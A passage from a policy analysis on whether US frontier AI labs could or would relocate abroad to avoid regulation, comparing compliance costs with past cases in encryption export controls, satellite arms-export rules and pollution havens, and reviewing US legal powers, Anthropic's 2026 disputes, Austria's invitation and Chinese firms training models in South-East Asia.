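The computing threshold partly sorts developers by wealth. Ten thousand chips running for 116 days, as in the earlier example, make about 28 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A company that can spend that much can also afford some paperwork, and even Wan's upper figure is only 1.2 per cent of that amount. Belfield argues more generally that developers with larger computing budgets tend to be better able to cope with scrutiny.

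Computing gets cheaper, however, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $69 million run would cost about $17 million after four years. Belfield says governments intend to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Until they do, the revenue test protects a young company that has raised enough money to train a large model but has few sales. In California, such a company still has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents.

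A company approaching $500 million in annual revenue has little reason to limit its growth to avoid the full duties. It takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than Wan's upper estimate of what a year of reporting costs. The EU AI Act also covers models that cost less to train. By the same arithmetic, training a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million.

These exemptions apply to paperwork and audits, which are the smaller part of the total cost, but not to federal measures that can cause delay. Neither the federal review nor the June order depended on a company's size, so a small lab whose model is unusually good at hacking could face the same wait as OpenAI.

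Moving also becomes worthwhile for a small lab at a much lower regulatory cost. Suppose a start-up could relocate for $2 million, would lose $500,000 a year by moving, pays 20 per cent a year for capital and would escape 40 per cent of its regulatory costs. It would gain from moving once those costs passed $2.25 million a year. Reporting duties wouldn't cost it that much even if they applied. A year-long ban on serving foreign customers could cost that much if half of the start-up's $5 million in annual revenue came from abroad.

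## What happened when encryption, satellites and polluting industries faced similar costs

US makers of encryption software and communications satellites spent years under export licensing, and both industries warned that it would make them lose their markets to foreign competitors. Pollution laws are more like compliance rules for deploying AI, and economists have studied since the 1970s whether these laws drive factories abroad.

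### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed most encryption exports under the ITAR, the regulations that also cover weapons. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Products with longer keys generally needed case-by-case approval, though the department was more lenient with banks and US companies' foreign offices.

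A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. That machine could have tested every possible key in 15 days. At the same speed, testing every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years. The council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

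Most companies complied. Writing two versions of a program cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining both cost much more, so many vendors sold the exportable version, with its weaker encryption, to everybody. Netscape offered a browser with 40-bit encryption over the internet and a stronger one in boxes sold in the United States and Canada. Far more Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. Licensing could also be slow, even for routine requests. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had expected routine approval.

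The committee tried to estimate these costs but largely gave up. It could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, covered only products that did nothing but security, while the high figure, tens of billions, covered every product that might include encryption. Industry estimates also varied widely. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was "at risk".

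Sales losses were hard to measure partly because it was unclear what counted as a lost sale. If a foreign buyer rejects an American word processor partly because its encryption is weak, the loss might be the whole price or only the value of one feature. A buyer who expects licensing delays may never ask for a bid, so the vendor doesn't know it lost a sale. And a buyer who chose a foreign product might have chosen it for its price. Claims about revenue that AI labs lose to export rules will have the same problems.

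The foreign supply of encryption products grew. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a 1999 George Washington University survey, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Several sellers advertised their freedom from US rules. An Estonian company promised long keys and no back doors, and a British one called American exports "crippled".

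The count is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it measures products rather than sales. The team found the 149 new products in three weeks, mostly with web search engines, so some of the increase may reflect better searching. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the work. The December 1997 survey also listed 963 American products, more than the rest of the world combined. Above all, internet use was growing fast everywhere, and foreign programmers would have written security software for it under any US policy. Hoffman and colleagues left it to later research to separate these causes.

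Individual companies show more clearly how displacement worked. Brokat, a German firm, started by offering banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the US limit had helped a rival enter a much larger business than encryption. Check Point, an Israeli firm that led the world market for firewalls, is a less convincing example of displacement. It earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength, so the export limit can't explain much of its success there.

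A few American companies took the work abroad. Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker, planned in 1997 to sell encryption through a Russian supplier founded by former Soviet space scientists, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into whether Sun had given the Russians technical help. Nine months later, Sun was still holding the product back, according to a Wall Street Journal article posted to a cryptography mailing list by EKR (1998) in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*. Sun's lawyers had said it needed no permission, but the company sold a lot of computers to the US government and wanted to be a "good citizen". Sun stayed in the US, but the executive in charge of the plan resigned to start an independent security company in Europe with the Russian firm's founder and much of its development team.

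RSA Data Security, another Californian company, had more success. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane to sell encryption with keys of any length. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*, the products could contain no US technology and no US employee could work on them. RSA met those conditions by hiring two Australians who had already written a free encryption library. Its president told Tech Monitor that moving production offshore was the only way to compete with foreign rivals in global markets. But RSA hardly escaped regulation, because it spent months negotiating the arrangement with the Commerce Department and kept its headquarters in California.

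The government gave up most of the limits soon afterwards. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued that January by the agency that later became BIS, allowed encryption exports to individuals and companies almost everywhere. Most products needed only a technical review and could ship 30 days after the company submitted them, according to the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). In October 2000 the bureau dropped the wait for the European Union and eight other countries. It processed 37 per cent fewer encryption licence applications in fiscal 2000 than the year before. The bureau said the new framework was a response to developments in the international market.

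### Satellites under arms-export rules

Commercial communications satellites have changed regulator three times in two decades. They moved from the State Department to the more lenient Commerce Department in 1996. Congress sent them back in March 1999, after a congressional committee found that two American manufacturers had helped China analyse a rocket failure without a licence. State then licensed satellites as munitions, and manufacturers had to follow its rules at every stage from marketing to delivery.

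US manufacturers' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 42 per cent in 2002–2006, and their average yearly revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion. These figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which used a mandatory government survey with 202 responses.

The end of the late-1990s telecommunications boom is another possible explanation, because the boom had favoured American companies in particular. They had built most of the large fleets of low-orbit satellites, such as Iridium and Globalstar, and those orders ended once the fleets were in place. A slump that hit every manufacturer equally would have shrunk the world market and left shares unchanged, but these figures imply that world revenue fell only slightly, from about $10.5 billion a year to $10 billion.

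According to the laboratory's launch figures, the US share of all commercial communications satellites fell from 84 per cent in 1994–1998 to 65 per cent in 2002–2006, a drop of 19 points. The US share of large geostationary satellites, which excludes the low-orbit fleets, fell by 10 points, from 72 to 62 per cent. By this rough comparison, the end of the low-orbit fleets may account for about half of the 19-point drop.

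The 1999 rule can't explain all of the remaining ten points either. Six of them came in 1999–2001, and because satellites take several years to build, many of those launched in that period had been ordered before the rule changed. The State Department had also licensed satellites in 1994 and 1995, which were part of the earlier, better period.

Licensing accounts for some of the loss. Companies in the survey attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about $588 million a year, to the arms-export rules. The State Department refused fewer than 1 per cent of applications, and companies blamed slow processing for most of the losses. Compliance cost the industry $49 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of its sales, so the reported annual lost sales were 12 times as large. The estimates for a frontier lab show the same pattern, with delay costing far more than paperwork.

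Even if every reported loss was real, $588 million is only a quarter of the $2.4 billion fall in yearly manufacturing revenue. The true figure could be higher, since companies can't report lost sales to customers who never approached them. Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* reports a much larger estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, made by the Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for reform. At roughly $2 billion a year, export controls would account for nearly the whole decline, which is hard to reconcile with the launch data.

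European manufacturers advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts covered by US arms-export rules, so a buyer didn't need US government permission to resell or launch them. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes how a European star tracker, an instrument that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing, was redesigned to replace its American components with French ones. Some American companies said that the European Space Agency had told its contractors to find suppliers outside the United States. But European governments had other reasons to support their own space industry, and when American companies were asked to add their own explanations for foreign competition, they most often cited European protectionism.

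The American space industry shrank in one market without leaving the country. Total US space sales grew by 44 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and the workforce grew by 22 per cent over about the same period. Foreign customers accounted for only 6 to 10.5 per cent of sales, while US defence customers accounted for about a third. Small suppliers fared worse, and some stopped trying to export.

Reform of satellite export controls took fifteen years. SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reports the new rules for most commercial, scientific and civil satellites, which moved from the State Department back to the Commerce Department that year. In its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote cautiously that the reform "may have a positive impact" on competitiveness. Only 26 per cent of the 3,780 organisations that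 answered its survey had used the export control system for space products. According to the same survey, foreign sales were already recovering under the old rules, rising from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, much faster than domestic sales (Nelson, *U.S. Space Industry Deep Dive Assessment*, 2014).

### Pollution rules and the factories that moved

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental laws push dirty industries to countries with weak ones. Economists usually distinguish this from the pollution haven effect, the more modest claim that stricter rules somewhat reduce a country's output of polluting goods, other things being equal. The effect can be real even if few factories leave, because wages, transport and access to customers may matter more.

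Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues reviewed early studies in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and concluded that there was little evidence that environmental rules had a large effect on trade or plant location. One reason was that compliance made up only about 2 per cent of costs across US industry, by a government estimate they cite, though considerably more in industries such as chemicals and metals. If a factory can save at most 2 per cent by moving to a country with no rules, slightly higher freight costs can cancel the saving.

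Many of those studies compared industries at a single point in time, which can hide any effect of regulation. Polluting industries often need a lot of capital, so they may cluster in rich countries, which also tend to have strict rules. Governments may also set looser rules for industries they expect to leave. Later researchers therefore followed the same industries or companies as the rules changed.

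*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also saw the largest increases in net imports. For the average industry, regulation increased net imports by an amount equal to about 10 per cent of the total growth in trade, so most of that growth had other causes.

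In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Hanna studied multinational companies with American plants in counties where the Clean Air Act imposed tougher rules. The rules led these companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5 per cent and their foreign output by about 9 per cent. The new investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, which suggests the companies were not simply looking for the weakest laws.

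Activity moves more readily when it doesn't have to cross a national border. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared US counties that faced stricter rules because they failed federal air standards with counties that met the standards. Over 15 years, the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, which would make the national loss smaller. A company leaving California for Texas to avoid a state law would fit this pattern better than one leaving for Dubai.

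The average also hides large differences between industries. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier measured how easily each industry could move, using its transport costs, investment in plant and tendency to cluster near similar firms. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs were among the least mobile. Cement, for example, is heavy, cheap for its weight and made in expensive kilns. An average dominated by such industries understates the effect of regulation on more mobile ones.

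Battery recycling is one industry that could move abroad. When the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, American companies could easily truck used batteries to Mexico, which already had recycling plants. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022) that exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican plants increased production. Babies' health at birth worsened near those plants, so some of the harm moved to Mexico with the recycling.

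### What a frontier lab has in common with them

Four features best explain the different outcomes: how easy the product is to copy, how much it relies on fixed facilities and equipment, whether foreign substitutes are good enough, and how much the company depends on its government.

| | Encryption software | Satellites | Polluting factories | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | High | Low | Low | High for weights, low for the ability to train the next model |
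| Fixed plant | Very little | Specialised factories | Often very large | Very large data centres |
| Foreign substitutes | Close, using the same public algorithms | Good, mainly European | Varies by product | Available, but behind the best US models |
| Dependence on government | High for some suppliers | High | Low | Mostly private customers, but government influences releases |

The National Research Council remarked that one copy of a program taken abroad could be used to make any number of others, and this applies equally to the weights of a finished model. Producing the next model takes far more resources than an encryption company needed. RSA could set up in Australia because it mostly needed two skilled people and a free code library, while the training run in the earlier example needed ten thousand chips and the power and buildings to run them.

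That dependence on physical plant makes a lab more like a cement works, except that a cement works has to be near its customers, while a data centre can serve people on another continent. A lab therefore loses less than a cement maker by building new capacity abroad, but moving existing capacity is just as hard. Regulation is more likely to affect where a lab builds next than to make it abandon what it has, just as the multinationals Hanna studied expanded abroad while keeping plants at home.

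Compliance costs support the same conclusion. In the previous section's illustrative example, they came to about 3 per cent of a large lab's revenue, mostly from delay, which is not far from the 2 per cent for US manufacturing, where the effects on location were small. But the recyclers and satellite makers show that the average can mislead, since a rule can be cheap for an industry as a whole and still be decisive for one product or group of customers.

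Foreign substitutes for encryption were unusually good because the strongest algorithms were public. A Finnish company could match American security exactly, and a buyer could check the key length on the box. AI models are harder to compare, and foreign open-weight models trail the best American ones by some months. But an export rule can cancel that lead, because customers who can't buy the best model will compare only the others. The 40-bit limit left American companies with a worse product to sell abroad, whereas the June 2026 directive left Anthropic unable to offer either of its two newest models.

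Sun held back a product that its lawyers said it could sell without permission, partly because the government was a customer. US defence orders helped satellite makers stay in business while they lost foreign customers. A frontier lab earns most of its money from private customers, but it needs the government's goodwill to release models on time. Anthropic's cooperation after the June directive resembles Sun's restraint more than RSA's use of a subsidiary in Brisbane.

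Brokat took about four years to win its market, and the US share of satellite revenue declined over most of a decade. Foreign rivals in both industries had time to win customers because the rules stayed in force. The June directive ended too soon for a competitor to build anything in response, but it lasted long enough for a buyer to start looking for a second supplier.

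## Whether a US frontier lab could move abroad

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop a lab from leaving, and probably would. This challenges the assumption, in the cost comparison so far, that a lab is free to leave if leaving saves money. The essay concerns a lab that wants to get out of the US government's reach altogether, which is much harder than opening an office abroad. Such a lab would have to take its chips, staff, money and know-how with it, because the government could still pressure it if it kept renting American computers.

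### The powers to stop a departure

Shipping a controlled chip out of the country is an export even if the lab keeps the chip. The president controls the agencies that write the EAR, so the government can add a licence requirement without asking Congress and then refuse the licence. Redwood thinks smuggling would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move advanced chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would need to move millions and take them out of data centres that are easy to watch.

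But not every export needs a licence, and Redwood discusses this only briefly. With most of the Diffusion Rule gone, a lab may not need one to send chips to a close ally such as Britain. Redwood also writes that moving a lab's intellectual property would be illegal, but the rule's control on model weights is gone too. The government would have to create a new restriction after it learned of the plan, though it could do this quickly, as it did in June. A lab that had already copied its weights to London might not have broken any rule, although a later order could restrict what it did with them there.

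The other power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once a president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Relocation involves such transactions at almost every step, from leasing a foreign building to moving cash into a foreign bank. Redwood therefore expects IEEPA to work even against a lab that left all its chips behind. Executives who defied either law could go to prison.

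The government might struggle to show a threat from abroad, because an American company would be making the decision to leave. The government would presumably argue that the threat is foreign control of frontier AI. Redwood thinks this argument would probably succeed, because the clause has been applied broadly in the past. A court recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which relied on the same Act, but Redwood argues that tariffs are taxes, whereas a ban on leaving would be an outright restriction.

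It is less clear whether a president could use IEEPA to stop a lab from exporting its weights. Since 1988 the law has exempted exports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that weights are information too. However, the exemption doesn't cover material already under export controls on certain security grounds, so Commerce could weaken the argument by putting weights back on its control list.

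### Computing, money and suppliers

A departing lab would need somewhere to train its models, even if nobody stopped it from leaving. Anton Leicht's essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, prompted by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a 2.2 gigawatt campus, as well as capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. The EU's entire public supercomputing network had about 57,000 AI chips, roughly 6 per cent of the number Amazon was providing to Anthropic, though the chips differ in power.

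Private projects would not have filled the gap in time. A planned 1 gigawatt site in France had only reached a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's proposed AI gigafactories will not operate before 2028. DW reported that the economist Clemens Fuest puts Europe's share of global AI infrastructure at less than 5 per cent. American companies also supply around 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), so a lab that rented servers in Europe might still be renting from an American company.

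A lab with its headquarters in London could try to keep renting computers in the United States, as many foreign companies do. Leicht strongly doubts that the US government would allow this, because it could restrict remote access as well as the chips themselves. The chip rule of November 2026 makes such a restriction more plausible, since it already restricts computing for companies based in China. Extending the restriction to a company in Britain would take a new rule and anger an ally. Anthropic would also find it awkward to object in principle, because it argued in 2025 that the United States should use export controls to keep its lead in AI.

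Buying new chips abroad would not solve the problem either. Redwood points out that the government could threaten to cut chip makers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the lab, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with US technology. The government could pressure banks in a similar way. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States, so a lab under US sanctions might have trouble paying salaries.

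In March, Leicht saw the stock market as another barrier, because moving would have let OpenAI list first and left Anthropic to raise money on a smaller exchange. That barrier is lower now that Anthropic has listed. But its new shareholders, who bought into an American company, would normally have to approve a change of legal home. The move would not necessarily save tax, because the United States generally keeps taxing a new foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it, unless the group does substantial business in its new home country.

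### Whether a president would act

Redwood compares a frontier lab leaving the US to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects weeks of front-page coverage and strong pressure on the president from security officials and Congress. The White House's July 2025 AI plan had already called AI dominance a national security imperative.

The government's conduct in 2026 supports the prediction. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk, which Rosen (2026) calls unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic had refused contract terms on military use but had not tried to leave the country. The June directive followed three months later. After taking these steps against a lab based in the US, the government seems unlikely to let it move to Paris.

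The same administration has been willing to let American companies sell advanced chips to China, which is the obvious counterexample. Redwood replies that chip sales earn profits for American firms and make foreigners depend on American technology, while a relocation does neither. Officials can also stop the chip sales if they change their minds, but they can't easily bring a company back. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that a president would have better reasons to block a lab's move than a chip sale.

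Official hostility to a particular lab could make a move abroad easier or harder. Fortune (2026) reported that after the June directive, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever". An official with that attitude might not mind losing the company as a supplier, but he would still have to explain why a foreign company should own models too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

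Redwood expects the government to block moves to allied countries too, perhaps by prosecuting executives and denying the company certain services. This is the weakest part of its prediction, especially if the lab moves slowly under a president who has no quarrel with it. No frontier lab has tried such a move, so the evidence is indirect. But the risk alone raises the expected cost of leaving. Suppose the lab in the earlier example, with $50 billion in revenue, had an even chance of being stopped after it had spent the money. Regulation would then have to cost it $15 billion a year, rather than $10 billion, to justify moving.

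### Growing abroad gradually

Leicht thinks nobody can poach a whole lab, and instead proposes that allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American labs' computing and business. Labs have been expanding abroad for some time. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI taking record amounts of office space in London. AI News put Anthropic's British staff at around 200. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI added 200 jobs in Dublin in October, bringing its planned hiring in Ireland to 450.

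Politics may have played some part. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) describes the expansion as a possible "political signal" to Washington. Redwood expects even a gradual departure to provoke a substantial backlash, but these offices have not visibly provoked one, perhaps because they don't look like a departure. A researcher in London can work on a model that trains in Indiana, on machines that remain under US jurisdiction.

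Data centres would matter more. Wright (2026), in *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*, reports that Together AI, a San Francisco start-up, will get 250 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia. Together AI is not a frontier lab, and this capacity is about a ninth of the power of the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic. Wright attributes the deal to Americans' dislike of data centres, so power and planning disputes can evidently send computing abroad even when export licensing is not the cause.

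Leicht does not present gradual growth as a way to escape regulation. He wants allies to host labs' data centres partly because a host country can threaten to turn them off. A lab would then depend on two governments. He also thinks the plan would work only if the allies reassured Washington and let it set some limits on technology transfer.

### Starting abroad

Founders who start a company outside the US avoid the relocation costs described in Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Mistral, probably the best-known European AI developer, started in Paris in 2023 with founders from Meta and Google DeepMind.

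Redwood accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money and whatever they remember. It doubts that remembered expertise would be enough to compete with labs that still have their code, weights and chips. Mistral's record fits this view so far, since its models have remained behind the American frontier. Money is part of the reason, as private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, according to Toma.

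Over ten or twenty years, researchers founding companies abroad could still matter more than existing labs relocating, and this would be harder to detect. A researcher who founds a company in Paris because she fears American export orders will not appear in any count of companies that left. Mistral is poor evidence of this effect because it started before the US government tried to license models.

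### Going to court

Labs can win in court against this administration, at least at first. A court blocked the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, and the government appealed, according to AI News. Export orders are harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for suing federal agencies. A lab would have to argue either that Commerce had exceeded its powers, the argument Legion LegalTech made in June, or that it had violated the Constitution.

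The constitutional argument is that code is speech. In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech*, the libertarian writer Thomas Knapp bases it on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s case about encryption exports, which he says a federal appeals court affirmed. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the appeals court withdrew a three-judge panel's 1999 ruling for the programmer so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never decided the case. Weights are also less like speech than the source code in *Bernstein*, which programmers write partly for other people to read.

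Time is the larger problem. A lab that is moving needs foreign landlords, banks and chip suppliers to keep dealing with it, but they might stop on the day of the order and wait until the final appeal is decided.

### What a successful move would escape

A lab that moved abroad would still bear many of the costs of regulation. The table uses the example of an American lab that moves its headquarters and research staff to London and keeps its customers.

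| Rule | What brings the lab within it | What changes after the move |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering models in the EU | Nothing |
| State safety laws | Broadly, doing business in the state | Little, while it serves customers there |
| US export licensing | Using US-origin technology, wherever it is | Little, unless the lab rebuilds its technology |
| Deemed-export rules | Showing controlled technology to foreign persons | Similar rules cover releases to nationals of third countries |
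| Federal review before release | Taking part voluntarily, under some pressure | Less pressure, but also less goodwill |

A lab has to give up European customers to escape European law, and even that may not be enough. In April 2026, when Anthropic was not yet offering its cybersecurity models in the EU, a Commission spokesman said the company still had to assess and reduce the models' risks because it had committed to the Code of Practice. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes him as saying the obligation covers a service that "may or may not be offered" in Europe.

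A lab that moved to the EU to get away from the US government would keep most of its American obligations and be more exposed to EU regulation. It might gain some protection from sudden US orders, and Austria later presented that protection as the main attraction. Toma argues that the protection is weak, because a government can keep its influence over a company by controlling just one critical input, such as chips or cloud services.

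### Threats to leave, and what the companies did

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Reuters, in a headline Abiri cites, reported that OpenAI might leave the EU. Within days Altman wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since signed the Code of Practice and is hiring in Dublin. Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from Europe, where OpenAI has never had its headquarters, although people often cite the remark as a threat to relocate.

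OpenAI's later warning about "regulatory arbitrage" concerned where companies develop AI. Its expansion in Ireland, where the AI Act applies in full, seems slightly at odds with that warning. But a company may open an applied AI lab in Dublin to be near customers and still choose its training sites based on cost and regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so predictions of an exodus from California were not really tested that year. By August 2026, the lighter SB 53 was in force and Google was concentrating senior AI staff at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads much of the work, had moved there. SB 53 did not deter Google, but it costs little to comply with, so we can infer little from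 this about the effect of a much harsher law.

Threats to leave may also work without any company leaving. If a legislature weakens a bill because companies say they will go, the companies stay and the threat later looks empty. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he gave a different reason, objecting that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. It is hard to know how much the companies' warnings influenced his decision.

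In Europe, companies have more often delayed products than left. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its US launch. Much of the argument in these cases was about privacy law, including whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts, so they are better evidence about the effects of data protection rules than about those of the AI Act.

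Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025 in a dispute about the AI Act itself. The company said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It remained in the European market, where the Act still applies to it.

American rules can also keep products out of Europe. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but following the US order, the agency still had no working access on 1 July 2026, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

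Redwood concludes that AI companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip. This seems right for a frontier lab threatening to move its whole business out of the US. A threat to withhold a product from the EU is more credible, because companies have done so before and can reverse the decision whenever they like.

Anthropic did not urge AI firms to leave the US after the June directive. *Anthropic urges AI firms to relocate if US government restricts free speech*, an AI-generated summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, attributed that advice to the company. The advice closely matches Knapp's opinion piece, which quotes Anthropic's statement before telling AI firms to leave. Anthropic's statement does not mention relocating. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

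### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

Britain was the first to try to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Officials worked on proposals for a larger London office and a dual stock listing, according to a Financial Times report described in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. Austria went further in late June, when its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that Europe explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union".

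Pröll offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how the plan would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* notes that he could have meant a subsidiary, an arrangement to keep data in Europe, or something looser. A subsidiary that sells access to models trained and stored in the United States would have lost Fable in June along with everyone else.

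In the letter, Pröll wrote that Europe would set Anthropic free. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* expressed doubt, citing the company's patriotism and likely retaliation from the Trump administration. It said Europe had some leverage, because American labs need foreign revenue to help pay for training and data centres. Leicht had warned in March that a public offer would force Anthropic to reject it publicly and would not improve the company's bargaining position, since Washington knew it couldn't leave.

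Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Commerce lifted the controls two days after the letter became public. On 14 July a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to its models. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg said the company would keep working with the US government on a sustainable framework for its customers. A Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

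By early December 2026, no move to the EU had followed, and no US frontier lab was publicly known to have moved its headquarters or main training abroad since the June directive. Labs don't always disclose where they train, so some training could have moved abroad unnoticed. A change of headquarters would be much harder to hide, particularly at a company that has just sold shares to the public.

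## Companies that moved training or headquarters because of US restrictions

Some Chinese AI companies have moved work abroad because of US rules, while the US frontier labs have not. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and the start-up Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. These cases show that AI development can cross borders quickly, but a US lab would have different reasons for moving.

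### Why a company could rent a chip it couldn't buy

The US licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips to China also covers companies headquartered there, wherever they take delivery, so Alibaba can't avoid it by having chips sent to its own building in Malaysia. In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. BIS later relaxed its position on some chips, and a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets it license sales of certain products to China, provided that shipments don't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States and the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users.

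Renting chips was different because the law controlled where the hardware went. If a Malaysian company bought Nvidia chips and kept them in Johor, Malaysia, an engineer in Hangzhou could train a model on them remotely without any controlled hardware going to China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have capped chip purchases by many of these foreign rental companies.

Renting could still be illegal in some circumstances. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, lists three: a company under US sanctions or on a US trade blacklist rents controlled computing without permission, a company hides its real owner behind a foreign shell company, or someone smuggles the chips into China. When BIS changed the rules in November 2026, it also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls those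 claims "significant but contestable". Companies that thought they were complying may therefore have to defend their earlier rentals.

### Training in South-East Asia

The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (November 2025), a Financial Times report, is the main public account of Chinese companies training models abroad. Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia, and that such training had increased steadily since the H20 restrictions that April. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. One data centre operator in Singapore said, "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models."

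Only part of each company's work moved. Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips at home for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. They also had to keep private data in China, so training to adapt a model to a Chinese client's own records stayed there too. According to Caijing, people in the industry call the arrangement "train abroad, infer at home".

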